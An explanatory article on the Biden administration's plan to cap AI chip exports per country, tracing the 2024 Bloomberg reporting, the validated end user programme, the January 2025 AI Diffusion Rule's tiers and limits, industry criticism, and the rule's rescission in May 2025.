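# The Biden administration's plan to cap AI chip exports to Gulf states by country

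## What was reported in October 2024, and the export rules behind it

In the autumn of 2024, Biden administration officials discussed capping sales of American AI chips to individual countries. AI chips are processors designed for the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models, and Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. American companies already needed government permission to ship the best chips to much of the world, and officials judged each sale separately. A cap would also have limited the total sold to all buyers in a country. The officials were thinking mainly of the Persian Gulf, where governments and companies close to them wanted to build very large data centres. In January 2025, a version of the idea became a regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew.

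### The Bloomberg report

The news broke on 15 October 2024 in Bloomberg Law's *US Discusses Capping Nvidia AI Chip Sales to Some Countries*. Its account of the talks came entirely from unnamed people "familiar with the matter". In the full text, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *US weighs capping exports of AI chips from Nvidia and AMD*, these people described a ceiling on export licences for certain countries, in the interest of national security. They said officials were focusing on Gulf countries with growing demand for AI data centres and the money to pay for them. The idea had gained support in the preceding weeks, they said, but the talks were at an early stage and plans could still change.

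The article contains no figure for any ceiling, no list of countries and no draft text. It also doesn't specify whether a "ceiling on export licenses" would limit the number of licences, the number of chips or the amount of computing power, which would restrict exports very differently. It names the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but as examples of places where a separate new programme would make licensing easier. A version in The Edge Malaysia (2024) adds that the move "would limit some nations' AI capabilities". That phrase is missing from the Spokane text and seems to be Bloomberg's own interpretation of the plan. It goes further than the aim of keeping chips away from China.

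Nobody in government confirmed the plan on the record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, declined to comment, as did Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Intel did not respond. A spokesperson for the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and security staff, would not discuss the talks but pointed Bloomberg to a joint statement from three weeks earlier, the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, the two governments promised to work towards a memorandum of understanding on AI, to protect the most advanced technologies, and to support investment and "efficient licensing". The statement contains nothing about quantities, so it neither confirmed nor denied the caps.

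Bloomberg quoted two NSC officials by name, Tarun Chhabra and Maher Bitar, but they had spoken almost four months earlier and on a different question. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), the moderator, Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post, asked them to set aside the risk of chips leaking to China. She asked whether they worried that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other Middle Eastern countries, with their money, cheap electricity and poor human rights records, would become the centre of the world's AI ecosystem. Chhabra answered that Washington would have to talk with governments about how they planned to use AI, particularly those with strong domestic surveillance. Bitar added that foreign intelligence services could endanger American personnel abroad, and said he did not mean any specific country. Neither man mentioned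 a limit on chip numbers. Their remarks are good evidence of worries that might lead to a cap, but they don't show that one was already under discussion in June.

### Export licences and how the rules measure a chip

An export licence is government permission that a seller must obtain before shipping a controlled item to a particular destination or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides applications after consulting other departments. The rules specify which items need a licence for which countries and how officials should approach each application. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, while under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant can justify an approval. American rules also apply to many chips made in Taiwan, because their design or manufacture depends on American technology.

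BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide whether a chip is advanced enough to control. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The older Nvidia A100 has a TPP of just under 5,000.

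According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, TPP replaced an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS", in October 2023. One control threshold since then has been a TPP of 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert by the firm Wiley. The A100 narrowly exceeds that threshold. BIS also added a test of performance density to stop buyers from getting around the threshold by combining many smaller chips. Because TPP adds up across chips, it can also be used to measure a whole country's chips. For example, 1,000 H100s amount to 15.8 million TPP, as do roughly 3,170 A100s.

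### From individual licences to pre-approved data centres

Until late 2023, a company could generally ship such chips to the Gulf without a licence. The October 2022 controls were aimed at China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new licence requirement covered countries on three existing lists: those that raise national security concerns, those that raise missile technology concerns, and those under a US arms embargo. Countries that also appear on certain lists of allies were exempt. Bloomberg counted more than 40 affected countries across the Middle East, Africa and Asia, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

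BIS gave diversion as its reason, meaning the resale or forwarding of chips to a buyer or country not allowed to receive them, in this case China and Macau. It did not aim to stop the Gulf trade, and the rule set a presumption of approval for exports to destinations other than Macau and countries on the arms-embargo list. BIS presumed denial, however, if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. The default decision therefore depended on the destination and on who owned the buyer, regardless of how many chips the country already had.

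Officials soon began to care about volume. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by the trade publication AJOT, that US officials had slowed licences for large chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security implications of AI development there. For several weeks they had delayed applications or left them unanswered, including some for customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. There was no firm definition of a "large" shipment. The officials wanted time to work out a strategy for chips overseas, including who would manage and guard the facilities that train AI models. Part of their concern was remote access, the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips might instead rent time on them in a Gulf data centre.

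The slowdown gave officials only crude control over the total, since sellers could not plan around an unanswered application and the existing regulation still favoured approval. On 30 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a more orderly route in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). A validated end user is a buyer vetted in advance by the US government, which may then receive chips under a general authorisation, without a licence for each shipment. BIS had run such a programme for companies in China and India, and now opened a version of it to data centres in countries where chip exports required a licence, except those under arms embargoes. Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*, that the change could ease deliveries to the Middle East.

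The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required applicants to list their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. They also had to explain their physical security and cybersecurity, their checks on staff, and how much computing power each intended use required. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would review each application, along with any assurances from the host country's government. Approved operators had to accept on-site reviews by American officials and report twice a year on their stock of chips, their customers and what the chips were used for. Approval covered only named locations, so operators could not move chips to an unauthorised site. BIS expected about ten applications.

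### Why a cap could accompany easier licensing

The easing in September is compatible with the ceiling discussed in October, because vetting customers one by one doesn't limit how many chips a country receives in total. Vetting can establish that an operator knows who its clients are, keeps its chips under guard and refuses Chinese companies. But if ten operators in one country pass the review and each installs 20,000 H100s, the country ends up with 200,000 of them, or about 3.2 billion TPP, even if every approval is sound.

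Under individual licensing, officials could hold down the total number of chips going to a country by answering applications slowly, as they had done since the spring. A general authorisation removes that limit, because a vetted operator no longer has to apply before each purchase. A national cap would restore a limit. The September rule did not set one, although BIS would have had much of the data to enforce it, since operators had to report their inventories.

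Bloomberg's sources said only that the new policy would "build on" the data centre programme, so exactly how the two fit together is an inference. Friedland (2024), in the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar inference at the time, reading the programme and the rumoured caps together as an attempt to continue a lucrative trade while keeping the chips out of the wrong hands. That reading fits the fear of diversion well but Chhabra's worry less well, because a government that uses its own chips for surveillance has not diverted anything.

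### The Gulf, G42 and Microsoft

Officials were particularly uneasy about the volume of chip exports to the Gulf, for several reasons. Gulf governments had the money to buy chips in very large numbers and cheap energy to run them, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia hoped AI would make their economies less dependent on oil. They also had working relationships with Chinese technology suppliers. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had just agreed with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo on a research centre in Riyadh when Bloomberg reported the licensing slowdown.

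G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, raised all of these concerns. Lim (2024) writes in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the company was founded in 2018 and that its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. He also signed, for the UAE, the joint statement to which the NSC referred Bloomberg. G42 had extensive links with Chinese companies, including Huawei, a telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. After the New York Times reported on these ties in November 2023, G42 announced that it would break with its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides.

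In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Chhabra welcomed the deal at the June event because it offered the UAE an alternative to Huawei, though he warned that replacing old infrastructure and building confidence would take time. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, gives some of the terms. G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. A later phase might include exporting model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training that determine how it responds.

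Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing and doubted that the safeguards were adequate. Some of this doubt was about how completely G42 had broken with China. G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took over those stakes.

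Despite the slowdown, the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE. One of Axios's sources dated the approval to September 2024. The licence barred staff of Chinese organisations, people physically in China and anyone on the main US export blacklist from the facility, and prohibited training models for people from countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft later disclosed that its licences from the Biden years had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. If that conversion follows the TPP scale, the total was about 107 million TPP, or some 6,800 H100s. The conditions Axios reported covered who could use the chips and gave no guidance on how many more such facilities the UAE should have.

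### Disagreement among officials

The Bloomberg article describes a split inside the administration over how aggressively to use chip exports as leverage. Some officials had come to believe that the United States could use export licences to win concessions from countries and companies that wanted Nvidia's products, such as weaker ties with China, and the case of G42 had already shown that this could work. They favoured tighter limits on exports worldwide while the United States had the stronger bargaining position. Others warned that if American chips became too difficult to buy, customers would turn to China once Chinese chips improved, and the United States would lose its influence over how those countries built AI.

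Much of the disagreement was about how soon Huawei could offer a good alternative to American chips. Both camps could accept that Chinese chips were then inferior, and that a good alternative with fewer conditions attached would weaken the American position. Advocates of restriction thought such an alternative was a distant possibility. If they were right, American companies would lose few sales to Chinese competitors for years under a cap. Otherwise, a cap might help those competitors find their first large foreign customers. Bloomberg also cautioned that country caps could be hard to enforce, and that the administration might not finish a comprehensive policy before Biden left office about three months later.

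## The case for national caps, and how the January 2025 rule set them

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. It exempted 18 allies and kept an existing near-ban on chips for China and other countries under arms embargoes. Officials now had to defend caps in public, which they had declined to do in October. Some of their reasons call for a firm limit on the chips in a country, while others call only for a limit that Washington can trade away.

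### Keeping the largest training clusters at home

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure", which companies use to train the most advanced models, in the United States and closely allied countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He told reporters that the United States had already let chips and batteries move offshore and then spent hundreds of billions of dollars to bring them back, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The Lexington Institute's *Biden’s Parting Shot on AI* quotes a speech from that day in which Biden drew the same comparison with computer chips.

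The case for caps depends on a prediction that larger clusters, the thousands of linked chips on which developers train a leading model, will keep producing more capable models, and that those models will soon matter for war and economic power. If so, it matters which governments have the largest clusters on their soil. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) reports that Sullivan cited developers who expected AI to overtake people in physics, biology and engineering "in the very near future". In *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the center's Gregory Allen linked the rule to the previous month's news that OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 85% on a reasoning test on which the best models had recently managed about 5%. Many in the field took this as a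 sign that progress would continue, and Allen thought the administration had resorted to an emergency tool.

This argument supports a limit on quantity more directly than the others do. A foreign government could seize a data centre in its jurisdiction even if the operator is honest and vetted. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another think tank, had described the idea a month earlier as a "strategy of control", which would keep cutting-edge AI within a small group of allies. The idea also outlasted the Biden administration. In July 2025 Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the Trump administration to preserve incentives for companies to keep most of their frontier training capacity in the United States.

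But a national total is an imprecise way to pursue this aim. Chips scattered across dozens of small data centres are much less useful for training a leading model than the same number in one cluster, yet they count equally toward a country's cap.

### Diversion and remote access

Sullivan also said the rule would make it "hard" for America's competitors to evade export controls through smuggling and remote access. The 2023 licence requirement covered the Gulf and Central Asia but left much of the world open, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that smugglers move on whenever Washington adds a few more countries to the controls. A worldwide licence requirement leaves them fewer places to go. A national cap also limits how many licensed chips could leak from any one country,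 and it pushes large buyers towards operators that American officials have vetted. One official told reporters that the system would help BIS monitor where chips went.

CNAS, a Washington security think tank, endorsed the rule's core aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could set off stockpiling and smuggling (CNAS, 2025). But most of the protection against smuggling would have come from licensing and vetting, because a cap of 50,000 chips does little to stop someone from diverting the first 5,000.

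The rule's conditions on remote access were also fairly narrow. A vetted operator needed permission to train a "controlled" model for a company headquartered outside the exempt countries. A model was controlled if it took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and its developer kept its weights private. No existing model met the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The rule expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for inference, which means running a finished model. An ordinary Chinese company could therefore still have rented Gulf chips to run a model or train a smaller one, although some operators had to give BIS lists of their customers.

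### Bargaining while American chips had no rival

In early January 2025, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China urged Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, to use demand for American AI as leverage. They called it "an opportunity to pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit" (quoted in Hawkins and Leonard, 2025, *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*). The precedent was G42's break with China in return for Nvidia chips and its deal with Microsoft. Allen said the rule applied the logic of that deal to the whole world. UAE diplomats had told him their country would separate from China in AI because American technology was so much better.

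A cap gives Washington something to offer in such negotiations, because a country that can already buy all the chips it wants has no reason to make concessions for more. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) treats computing power as the leverage the United States could use to shape the spread of AI.

The leverage would last only while buyers had no other supplier of advanced AI chips. Officials believed buyers had none, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for use at home. Carnegie cautioned that this advantage could fade as Chinese production grew. Chips were also scarce enough that Nvidia could sell every one its manufacturer made, so Allen expected the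 rule to shift sales from some countries to others without reducing the company's revenue. Nvidia and much of the industry strongly disagreed.

Using chips as a bargaining tool conflicts with the wish to keep large clusters in the United States. Bargaining requires Washington to be willing to sell extra chips, but if the location of clusters is what matters, it should refuse them even to a country that offers excellent terms. The rule was a compromise between these aims and a third, promoting American exports.

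### Surveillance, weapons and spying

The concerns two National Security Council officials raised in June 2024 do not depend on chips reaching China. Tarun Chhabra worried that governments could use AI to "supercharge" domestic surveillance, and Maher Bitar worried about foreign spying on American personnel abroad.

BIS included part of this reasoning in its official justification, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could assist mass surveillance and offensive cyber operations, and help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. Raimondo told reporters that adversaries could use AI to "run nuclear simulations, develop bio weapons and advance their military".

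The cap itself does little to limit surveillance, because a security service could probably analyse its camera feeds and phone records with far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. The more relevant safeguards applied to companies that wanted to exceed the cap, which had to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. These companies also had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. That screening addresses spying on the data centre itself, but not Bitar's broader concern.

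### From a Gulf plan to a worldwide rule

The next major leak after October was a Bloomberg report by Hawkins and Leonard, which Fortune carried on 9 January 2025. It described three groups of countries, soon called tiers. Unnamed sources gave a cap of about 50,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) for each country in the middle group from 2025 to 2027. They said the broader goal was to ensure that the United States and its allies always had more computing power than the rest of the world. The rule that BIS released four days later matched all these numbers.

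The caps in the rule are plainly the same idea as the "ceiling on export licenses" that Bloomberg had reported in October, but those earlier discussions focused on the Gulf, while the rule limited exports to most of the world. Sullivan said that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to draft the rule, which means they began around May 2024. Officials were slowing large shipments to the Gulf at the time, and Bloomberg's first report on caps was still five months away. The October talks were therefore probably part of a larger project already under way, but Sullivan's account doesn't establish whether that project was global from the start. When officials defended the rule publicly, they did not explain when or why they had widened the caps.

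Outside analysts offer two plausible reasons for choosing a general rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment, months of negotiation over G42 had convinced officials that they could not repeat the process for every deal and country, so they wanted a standard system for bulk approvals. Smugglers had also moved to Southeast Asia, which made a regional rule less useful. A general rule also avoided singling out the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though no official gave this as a motive.

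Officials said they acted so late in Biden's term because they estimated that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and feared that buyers would stockpile chips if the rule were delayed, as Huawei had done before earlier controls. But exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, which left the Trump administration to decide whether to enforce it.

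### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence for the most advanced AI chips worldwide. Companies could ship without one to 18 places besides the United States, six outside Europe (Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). Officials told Allen they had looked for close allies with a record of cooperating on sensitive technology and preventing smuggling. That left out Israel and Poland, among others. The exemption also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so G42 could not have used it to equip a data centre in France.

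The rule was strictest for Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for any shipment there, and for shipments to any company headquartered there or with a parent company there, wherever it wanted to install the chips.

Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, received the same allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), regardless of its size. This was a single total for all three years from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval for licences until a country reached its allocation, and then follow a "policy of denial". BIS would count only chips it licensed from 1 January 2025, so chips that reached the UAE earlier did not reduce its allocation. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the allocation would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries,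 but that India would probably exhaust it quickly.

### Ways around the cap

A country could raise its allocation by up to 100% if its government gave Washington suitable assurances. The regulation does not list these assurances. Allen understood that the country would have to separate from China in AI, while Defense One mentions assurances on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

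Small purchases needed no licence and did not count against the allocation. The limit for each buyer was 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, per calendar year. It applied to the buyer's combined purchases, although several summaries, including Defense One's, describe it as a limit on each order. The regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries could not each claim an allowance. Shell companies with concealed owners might still have claimed separate allowances, and the Carnegie Endowment recommended cutting the limit to about 300 H100s. The regulation also set no national total for small purchases, so thirty unrelated companies buying 1,700 chips each could have imported 51,000 in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

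It is slightly uncertain whether Gulf buyers could have used the exception for small purchases. A separate clause lists the exceptions available for chips going to countries on older watch lists, which include the UAE, and this one is missing. The official press release describes it as open to all countries except those under arms embargoes, so the omission was probably a drafting error.

The largest exits were for companies. BIS divided its September 2024 programme for validated end users (VEUs), data centre operators vetted in advance, into two parts:

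- **National VEU status** allowed a company to build in one named country, up to a limit that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company's clusters about a year behind those it expected developers to use for the most advanced models. A company from outside the 18 allies could qualify only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.
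- **Universal VEU status** was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, such as Microsoft, and covered data centres in any country not under an embargo. A company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

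The 7% is a share of the company's own computing power. Defense One gives it as a share of global AI capacity, which would be far larger.

BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips exported to either kind of VEU did not count against the host country's allocation. Both kinds had to meet demanding standards for physical security and cybersecurity, report their chips twice a year, and show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment.

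### What the limits meant for the UAE

At about 15,824 TPP per H100, the limits for the UAE convert into chips as follows.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Counts against the UAE's allocation? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary licences, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | up to about 100,000 | Yes, against the higher allocation |
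| Small purchases, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | No |
| One national VEU, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 | No |
| One national VEU, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | about 100,000 | No |
| One national VEU, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 | No |
| One universal VEU | 7% of its own total | depends on the company | No |

If the UAE had signed an agreement doubling its allocation and G42 had obtained national VEU status, the country could have imported about 100,000 H100s under ordinary licences by 2027, and G42 another 320,000. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have added 70,000 under universal VEU status. The total of 490,000, which excludes small purchases, is almost ten times the default allocation. A second Emirati company with national status would have had its own limit of 320,000. For comparison, in January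 2025 Allen described Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Tennessee, which had 100,000 H100s, as a world-leading facility.

The 790 million TPP was therefore a default limit with several exceptions, and the rule set no absolute ceiling on chips in the UAE. American officials controlled access to the larger exceptions. Without an agreement between the two governments, the UAE would have kept the default allocation and G42 could not have become a national VEU, although Microsoft could still have applied for universal status and expanded there. If either government later withdrew from an agreement, BIS could revoke the status of the companies that relied on it.

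The Biden administration never reached the broader agreement it had sought with the UAE, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The January 2025 rule included a list for countries that had earned a higher allocation. That list was still empty in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

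## The case against national caps, and how the rule was withdrawn

Nvidia, other technology companies and the European Commission all criticised the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Nvidia rejected the whole rule, while Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres around the world, wanted to abolish its numerical limits but keep controls aimed at dangerous users and uses. The Commission wanted every EU country exempted from the caps, but did not object to caps in general. The Trump administration took up several of these complaints when it abandoned the rule in May 2025, though the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

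### The fear of helping Chinese suppliers

Opponents warned most often that buyers who could not rely on American chips would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this argument in a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. Customers need to know that they can buy more computing power later, and Smith wrote that those in capped countries already doubted they could. He expected China to spread its AI technology as it had spread its 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs*, he also said Beijing was already telling governments that they could not rely on the United States.

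In *America Last*, a post for Oracle, Glueck (2025) explained that inferior Chinese chips might still win customers because buyers can compensate by installing more of them. Foreign orders would also bring Chinese manufacturers money that Beijing would otherwise have to supply in subsidies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

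Biden officials wanted the same outcome as Smith. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’* quotes a White House statement calling it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The officials thought the rule would achieve this because China had no advanced chips to spare for export, and because companies that passed American vetting could build far beyond a country's allocation.

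The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. Glueck accepted that Chinese technology might be "inferior for now", which was the officials' main point about 2025. But a customer choosing a supplier for ten years may care more about 2030, and the rule set no allocations after 2027. Neither Smith nor Glueck named a customer who had switched to Chinese chips, though the rule was only weeks old when they wrote.

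### Ordinary data centres and American sellers

Nvidia complained, without naming any products, that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware" and would do nothing for American security. Glueck (2025) had given more detail in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, which was based on a draft of the rule and appeared eight days before its release. He wrote that hundreds or thousands of commercial data centres used GPUs for routine work such as detecting bank fraud, in numbers far too small to worry about. The operator keeps the chips, so a customer cannot take them to China. Glueck wanted to regulate only specific dangers, such as weapons design, and the very large clusters that can train leading models, which he argued use too much electricity to hide.

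His point about who keeps the chips addresses smuggling better than remote access, because a Chinese company can rent chips without moving them.

Supporters could point to the exemption for small purchases. The National's *US Commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) reports that it was one of six mechanisms that the White House said would spread American technology responsibly. Glueck had called the exemption "almost meaningless", but he described it as a total shared by all exporters to a country, whereas the final rule allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s. That would be enough for most banks and hospitals, but not for Oracle.

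A large cloud company therefore needed universal VEU status, which let it place at most 25% of its computing power in all the non-exempt countries together and at most 7% in any one of them. Glueck's second post attacked these limits. He divided 25 by 7 and calculated that a company would use up its allowance after three and a half countries, leaving most of the others with nothing from vetted companies. But 7% was a maximum, so a company could instead have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

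Glueck had a better objection to the percentages. A company that installed more chips in the United States, even for video games, could also send more abroad. But he argued that a given number of chips in a foreign country either threatens security or doesn't. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries, one of the Biden administration's aims, than as a measure of danger in any one place.

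Glueck also identified an apparent drafting problem. Vetted companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard for sensitive US government data. According to Glueck, it requires data centres to be under American jurisdiction, so no foreign site could comply. If he read the standard correctly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to waive that requirement for the programme to work.

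The companies also had a commercial interest. Nvidia earned more from sales abroad than at home, and it had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle, according to Fortune (2025). Glueck claimed that the draft would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%, but he gave no calculation to support this. The figure is hard to reconcile with the shortage of chips at the time, or with Carnegie's judgement that the final allocations would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the controls would protect security without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, but she gave no estimate of the cost.

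Microsoft's plans suggest that the requirement to keep half its computing power in the United States would not have constrained it. It was about to spend $80 billion in a year on AI infrastructure, more than half of it in the United States, and Smith expected a "solid majority" of its computing power to stay there. The limits on individual countries were more likely to restrict the company.

### Friendly countries in the second tier

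Smith also objected to placing countries friendly to the United States in "Tier Two". His examples included Switzerland, Poland, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Glueck complained that Israel was in the same group as Yemen, and that the final rule left Switzerland and Poland off the list of exempt allies, though the leaked draft had included them.

The rule exempted ten EU members and set limits for the other 17. Members of the European Parliament said this threatened the EU's single market by dividing it into tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). In the Commission's response, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two officials said they wanted the EU to buy American chips "without limitations" and called it an economic opportunity for the United States,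 "not a security risk". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

Washington could have met these European complaints by exempting 17 more countries and keeping the caps on the Gulf. Smith wanted to go further and "eliminate the quantitative caps" everywhere, while keeping the security standards for data centres, which he thought reduced diversion to China.

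The reaction from the Gulf was milder. When Bloomberg first reported the idea in October 2024, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told reporters "I don't think it's anything new" (*UAE AI Firm's CEO Shrugs Off Possible Cap on Nvidia Chip Sales*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). The day after the rule came out, *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025) reported that some industry experts did not see it as all bad news for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Emirati officials pursued the matter in private, and chip exports came up repeatedly when they visited the White House in March 2025 (The National, 2025).

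The chance to double an allocation in return for assurances might have satisfied a government worried about supply, but it would have done less to satisfy one that resented having to give assurances when its neighbour did not.

### The complaint about consultation

BIS issued the rule a week before Biden left office, without first publishing a proposal for comment. Six trade associations protested to the president the same day in a letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). They wrote that BIS had not gathered data from the public or consulted industry and academia, and that the next administration would have to deal with any mistakes. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, accepted that exports to adversaries raised security concerns but said the lack of consultation had prevented proper analysis of the rule.

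The government's internal work on the rule was less hasty. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a "broad interagency process", and Jake Sullivan said it had taken eight months. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies could also comment until the compliance date of 15 May 2025. But they could comment only on a text that BIS had already adopted, so the associations were right about the procedure. Their complaint was a good reason to reopen the rule, but it has little bearing on whether national caps are a good idea.

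### The announcement of May 2025

In February 2025, Semafor cited a Bloomberg report that the new Trump administration was considering even tougher chip controls. But on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department promised a regulation to formalise the decision and, later, a replacement.

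The department gave largely the same reasons as the rule's opponents. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not mention Sullivan's argument that the largest training clusters should stay in the United States and allied countries.

The department issued the press release in two versions. In a PDF dated 12 May, it "initiated" a rescission and promised a Federal Register notice. On a web page dated 13 May, it "announced" a rescission and promised "a regulation". "Initiated" was more accurate, because BIS had not yet changed the regulations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS published an updated release on 16 May, so the web page is probably that update with the original date left in place. The web page also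 has softer wording on Huawei's Ascend chips, warning companies of "the risks" of using them.

BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, covering Chinese chips, the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and how to spot diversion. Szkutak (2025), in *Trump admin officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules*, reported that the replacement would probably rely on negotiations with individual countries. Older Biden-era rules still required government approval for chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

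### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The act gives lawmakers a chance to reject new rules. Commerce replied that all it had done was begin rescinding the rule and tell the public how it would use its discretion.

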